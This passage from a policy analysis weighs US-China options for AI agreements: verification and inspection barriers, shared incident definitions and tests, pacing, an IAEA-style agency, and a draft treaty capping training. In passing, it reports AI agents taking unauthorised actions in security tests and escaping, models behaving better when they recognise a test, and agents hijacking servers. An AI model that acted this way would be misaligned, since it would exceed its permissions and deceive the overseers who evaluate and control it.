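The Communist Party also decides who gets access. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots, doubles as an office of the Party's central leadership. The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so a promise from the foreign ministry would not be enough to open a military laboratory to inspectors. Inspectors might also need approval from Party organisations inside companies and universities.

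Inspection is harder at sites that do both civilian and defence research, such as Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. If an inspector asked to see a computing centre that served both, the university would have a legitimate reason to refuse, and a government that was cheating could give the same reason. Chinese inspectors would face a similar problem at American laboratories with Pentagon contracts.

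### The H20 and foreign hardware

Beijing is also suspicious of hardware that sends information to foreigners. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches", and the regulator published no proof.

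The suspicion had some basis. To catch smugglers, members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to verify their location, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains. A more recent commentary from Fudan University links Chinese fears of tampering and back doors to Washington's conditions on chip sales. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because every company that gives up Nvidia's chips is a possible customer for Huawei.

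This episode counts against verification schemes that rely on security features in American chips. A feature that reported a chip's location and activity to treaty inspectors would look much like what the regulator accused Nvidia of installing. China might more readily accept equipment, such as network monitors, that its own engineers had built or taken apart.

### Chinese writing on verification

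Chinese officials talk about monitoring AI but have not offered to let foreigners do it. In the statements MIRI collected, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that states should strengthen the evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". Neither said who would do the checking, and they may have meant China's own regulators.

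The white paper is more specific about other technologies. It supports a biological weapons protocol with "an effective verification mechanism", an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and verifiable cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals. On military AI, it calls for human control and a broadly based international framework but does not mention verification. Beijing has accepted the principle of verification in several fields but has not yet applied it to AI, at least in public.

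Chinese scholars have gone further. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, responds to a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during security tests. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, examine how the two countries could turn their goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. They also say that any workable arrangement needs more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

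This work does not commit Beijing to anything, but it shows that Chinese scholars can discuss the subject openly with foreigners. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, some American critics expect Beijing to use talks as a cover for complaints about export controls and accuse it of a long history of deception in arms control. A Chinese offer to host even a small trial inspection would be a good answer to them.

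### Would Washington accept Chinese inspectors?

The United States has admitted a rival's inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a privately run missile plant in Utah for 13 years. Russians also visited American bases under New START. An AI laboratory would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would learn far more from a company's code and training data than from a missile plant's gates.

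American law also has barriers to foreign inspection. The act that lets chemical weapons inspectors into the country also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China, so an inspector might need a licence to look at some of a laboratory's work. Congress would probably have to give inspectors a legal right to enter private companies. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons, partly because it feared that inspections would expose American companies' business secrets. China still supports such a protocol, though this carries little risk for it while Washington is opposed.

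A treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can always block one. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* recounts a major worry in that debate, that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that monitors could reliably detect an unmuffled 1,000-ton test anywhere, and one of about 100 tons in many areas of hard rock.

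That dispute has returned. Washington accuses China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, a tenth of the lower of those two figures. China's disarmament ambassador called the accusation "completely unfounded", according to Newsday. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the American mission to the UN called the test ban "an unverifiable treaty" when it announced an event on the subject in October 2026. Senators who reject the test ban because small explosions are hard to detect would probably raise the same objection about small, hidden training runs.

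A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could easily leave it. Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after China helped negotiate it. The United States also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019. Both treaties allowed withdrawal, and the United States gave reasons, including Russian violations of the second. China nevertheless complains in the white paper that "a certain country" has undermined arms control by leaving agreements. It had already hinted at the same criticism over Iran in a 2019 defence paper, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*.

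This history affects what people in China expect from an AI deal. The people Graylin and his colleagues met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Graylin thinks Washington lacks the officials to carry out a technical arrangement and the domestic coalition to sustain it. Americans can make a similar complaint about China, which broke off the 2024 talks over an unrelated dispute.

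The two governments may soon face a narrower question: whether to allow visits to each other's nuclear weapons sites. CNN reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had discussed with China reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites, and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had made no such proposal.

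## Which kinds of agreement could include China?

China could probably agree fairly soon to exchange testing methods or adopt shared definitions of AI incidents. Neither step would slow Chinese laboratories or require them to admit foreign inspectors. Joint preparation for pacing AI development also looks possible, though Beijing may want something in return. A treaty capping AI training would require inspections that neither Beijing nor Washington seems ready to accept.

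### Exchanging technical practice

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most modest proposal in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. US and Chinese government specialists would meet regularly to share what they know about a few risks, without negotiating anything. The risks would initially include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and faulty output that could wreck critical infrastructure. The specialists would also compare how they test models before release and keep them under control.

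The United States and China could agree to measures that each would take regardless of what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that officials negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each side already wanted. This approach works for any measure that benefits a country whatever its rival does. For example, if a Chinese laboratory learns to stop its model from helping someone make a pathogen, China is safer even if American laboratories learn nothing in return, so neither country needs to check what the other is doing.

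Both governments would have to keep some grievances out of the talks. China could not use them to complain about export controls or ask for access to American models, and the United States could not use them to press China to stop publishing model weights. The specialists could still discuss how to make open models safer. Washington already wants something similar, since Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover testing practices.

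This plan is weak because it covers only what each country would do anyway, which does not include slowing down. The specialists might also hold back their most useful material. For example, a good test of hacking skill contains working attacks, which the other side's military would want.

### Shared definitions and tests

A more demanding agreement would have the two countries use the same terms and accept each other's test results. Graylin and colleagues describe a session at the Shanghai conference where speakers borrowed an idea from private international law, the rules for disputes involving more than one country's law. The idea is that countries can keep different laws as long as they agree on how to handle cases that cross borders. For AI, they would need a common list of incident types, a common reporting format, thresholds for urgency and a shared set of tests.

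Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for this work, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. The reviews would be the most useful addition to the existing incident channel, because engineers from both countries could work out how an agent escaped and what would have stopped it.

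Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping contacts about AI incidents voluntary and narrow, and using them between emergencies so that they work during one. It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. That makes sense once investigators know who was responsible, but in the first hours of an intrusion they may not know whether it was an attack or an accident.

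An agreement on shared tests would need some checking, unlike an agreement on definitions. If a Chinese laboratory reports that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, American officials will want to know that the laboratory ran the agreed test on the model it released. They can repeat the test themselves if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model they would need access or a tester that both governments trust. Even an accurately reported result could mislead them, because some models behave better when they recognise a test.

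### The Incidents at Sea precedent

Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in 1972, as a precedent for cooperation without trust. During the previous decade, their ships and aircraft had passed dangerously close, bumped one another and staged mock attacks. In one collision, a Soviet ship struck the destroyer USS Walker while the Walker was keeping Soviet vessels away from an American aircraft carrier.

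The agreement left both fleets free to grow and to follow each other. It required captains to obey the existing international rules on avoiding collisions, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review what had happened. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, credits it with almost eliminating unsafe encounters over the next forty years.

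It worked between adversaries because a captain who avoided a collision benefited immediately and gave up no strategic advantage. Violations were also easy to see, and either crew could photograph a ship that came too close. The two governments owned the ships and could discipline their officers.

AI incidents differ on each of these points. The victim of an intrusion may not notice it for days or know where it came from. The AI agent responsible may belong to a private company, or to someone in a third country who downloaded a model. The navies started from collision rules that sailors everywhere already knew, and AI developers have no equivalent. Shared definitions would therefore help the two governments talk about an accident, but would do much less to prevent one than the naval rules did.

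The US-Chinese record at sea is less encouraging than the US-Soviet one. In 1998 the United States and China set up regular consultations on maritime safety, which Godek and Elmgren use as the model for their AI body. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009) judged that agreement inadequate after a confrontation over an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Five years later, according to the United States, a Chinese fighter came within 9 metres of a US Navy plane. The Japan Times (2015) found that the two militaries' later protocols were mostly non-binding, contained exceptions and sometimes meant different things to each side. The consultations have lasted, but that does not prove they made encounters safer.

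Pedrozo opposed offering China an agreement like the 1972 US–Soviet one on incidents at sea, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free navigation, while the United States and China interpreted the law of the sea in opposite ways. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that a new accord is hardly necessary, because existing US–China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the 1972 agreement work. If so, the problem at sea was that the two countries disagreed about which conduct was wrong. The same problem could arise with AI if China counted political content as a security incident and the United States did not.

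### Preparing to slow down together

Two American think tanks want the governments to start preparing for pacing. The report in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out before the September talks and proposed five results:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
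- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
- a statement by both presidents about loss of control

Trump and Xi agreed on the emergency line that month. The definition would be harder to agree on. The Center took the idea for it from a Chinese state television post that called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition. An agent that hijacks other people's servers is clearly a threat, while a cheap Chinese chatbot that takes customers from OpenAI is competition. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is both, and each government might want one for itself.

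The Center argues that publishing research on control could benefit the United States even if China published nothing. Chinese laboratories could use it to improve the safety of their open-weight models, which many Americans run. But research on control can also improve capabilities. For example, developers devised training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

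Fist, Khan and colleagues define pacing more precisely in their August report for the Institute for Progress (IFP). Governments would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A laboratory that crossed a threshold would have reason to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does now. They propose that the United States and China draft joint guidelines for managing these risks and discuss which verification tools each would use.

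Such an "if-then" agreement might suit Beijing better than an immediate slowdown. It would require nothing of China until a threshold was crossed, and moving compute to serving customers would then help spread AI through the economy, which some observers think matters more to Beijing than a lead of a few months. Compliance could also be partly verified, because power sensors can help distinguish training from answering questions, though they can't show whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable.

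In Center for Humane Technology's interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments should have verification technology ready before they agree on what to govern. Tim Fist describes a nuclear precedent in the same interview. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a Soviet missile factory used an X-ray scanner that measured the diameter of each missile leaving by rail but revealed little else about its design.

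Bessent objects to slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Talks would be one way to find out whether he is right. The larger difficulty is that IFP's other recommendations include much tighter chip controls. It estimates that these could raise American compute from about 10 times China's to well over 100 times. Together with measures against distillation and theft, they might extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years. Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, and they would probably read the two sets of recommendations together.

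### An agency on the nuclear model

OpenAI's leaders have supported a global body to govern AI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the New Delhi summit that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could coordinate AI regulation, according to Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In May, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the United States to lead such a body, with China as a member.

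The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology, publishes safety standards and checks that civilian material does not end up in weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency also relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools could be used on AI.

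An AI agency could begin by only setting standards. Its engineers might write common tests of whether models help users with pathogens or cyberattacks, and approve laboratories to run them. China would have to test for more than political content, and the United States would have to accept tests that foreigners had helped to write. The testers would need access to models before release, but not to every data centre. Graylin found more concrete support for this in Shanghai than for any other multilateral idea. Many participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe also wanted independent evaluators beyond the national safety institutes.

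The IAEA's history suggests that an institution can come before strict rules. The agency began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. But the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency that gave the leading AI powers the same choice would inspect almost every country except the United States and China, which have the leading laboratories.

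Who would lead is also unsettled. Lehane wants the United States in charge, while the people Graylin met were interested in a link to the UN. President Trump rejects global regulation in either form. A standards body might avoid this disagreement if the United States and China first recognised each other's tests and invited others to join later.

### A treaty to cap training

The most demanding proposal is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the main limits would be:

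| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in 2024, three times what the treaty would allow. Within 120 days, countries would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not easily complete a banned run.

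A cap on compute would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which IFP considers possible, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would in two years take 10²², the level that needs no oversight. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

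The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. The council could order a search of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each search would need consensus, so as drafted either government could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

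Enforcement would start with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and other members would agree not to retaliate. This would also apply to countries outside the treaty. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

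Both governments could see the treaty as a loss. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. China would accept a freeze while American companies still held the stronger models, a kind of bargain it has refused over nuclear weapons. Some critics object that countries outside the treaty would race ahead. MIRI replies that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter them.

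A bigger problem has emerged since 2025. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so even under a ban on training, models capable of that research would keep running in the monitored data centres. Inspectors would have to check what the models were doing, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that delay could make monitoring impossible.

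They accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. Those first steps would look much like the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, though the two reject a treaty as the goal. Beijing may also be less willing to start an exchange if it expects a cap at the end.

### Should Washington offer chips or delisting?

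The most common request Graylin heard in Shanghai was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. He suggests a conditional trial in which the United States would remove a few companies that do no sensitive work. This would give Beijing a visible sign of good faith, and the United States could put the companies back on the lists if China broke the terms. He acknowledges the objection that Washington would be giving up something real in exchange for goodwill.

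How much the United States would give up by removing a Chinese company from a blacklist depends on the list. Removal from the Commerce Department's list could let the company buy restricted technology, while removal from the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies would mostly help its reputation and business. The distillation advisory has made it harder to defend removing Alibaba, one of the companies lobbying hardest, from either list.

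MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for Chinese restraint, as does Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that China mainly wants to catch up and would neither accept nor keep serious limits as long as it thinks it can. He wants to close the gaps in chip export controls, and expects this to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would want limits on American AI and would fear being caught if it cheated.

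Cold War history gives this argument mixed support. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet Union was well behind. Those agreements created a hotline and banned some tests, but the first treaty limits on missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that a country far behind is less willing to match a pause.

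Chips may be losing value as an offer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it is already allowed to buy. But Chinese laboratories still want the stronger chips they have been renting abroad. Rented chips would also be safer to offer than exported ones, because the owner can cut off access if the customer breaks a promise, while chips already in China are hard to recover.

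China also has something to bargain with. According to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Beijing proposed in October to restrict exports of AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 exceeds that size. The United States has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable model, so the two governments may hold back their most dangerous models for their own reasons, without either having to make concessions to the other.

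An exchange of methods does not seem to require the United States to offer chips or delisting. Washington could reasonably offer a small delisting in return for something specific that it can check, such as a Chinese company letting outsiders repeat its safety tests. Trading advanced chips for a promise to slow down would be unwise until inspectors can verify the promise. Supplying chips would carry less risk under the MIRI treaty, because members could use them only under supervision, and access to them would be a reason to join.

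| Proposal | Asked of China | Asked of the United States | Checking needed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Send experts, leave chips aside | Share methods, leave open weights aside | None | Changes little that matters |
| Shared definitions and tests | Report incidents in agreed terms | The same | Repeat tests on some models | Disagreement over what counts as harm |
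| Preparation for pacing | Agree thresholds and tools | The same | Little now, much once a threshold is crossed | Looks like containment alongside tighter controls |
| Evaluation agency | Test for more than political content | Accept tests partly written abroad | Access to models before release | The nuclear model exempts the strongest powers |
| Cap on training and research | Freeze while behind, admit inspectors | Stop extending its lead, admit inspectors | Continuous, at nearly every large chip site | Existing models can already do AI research |
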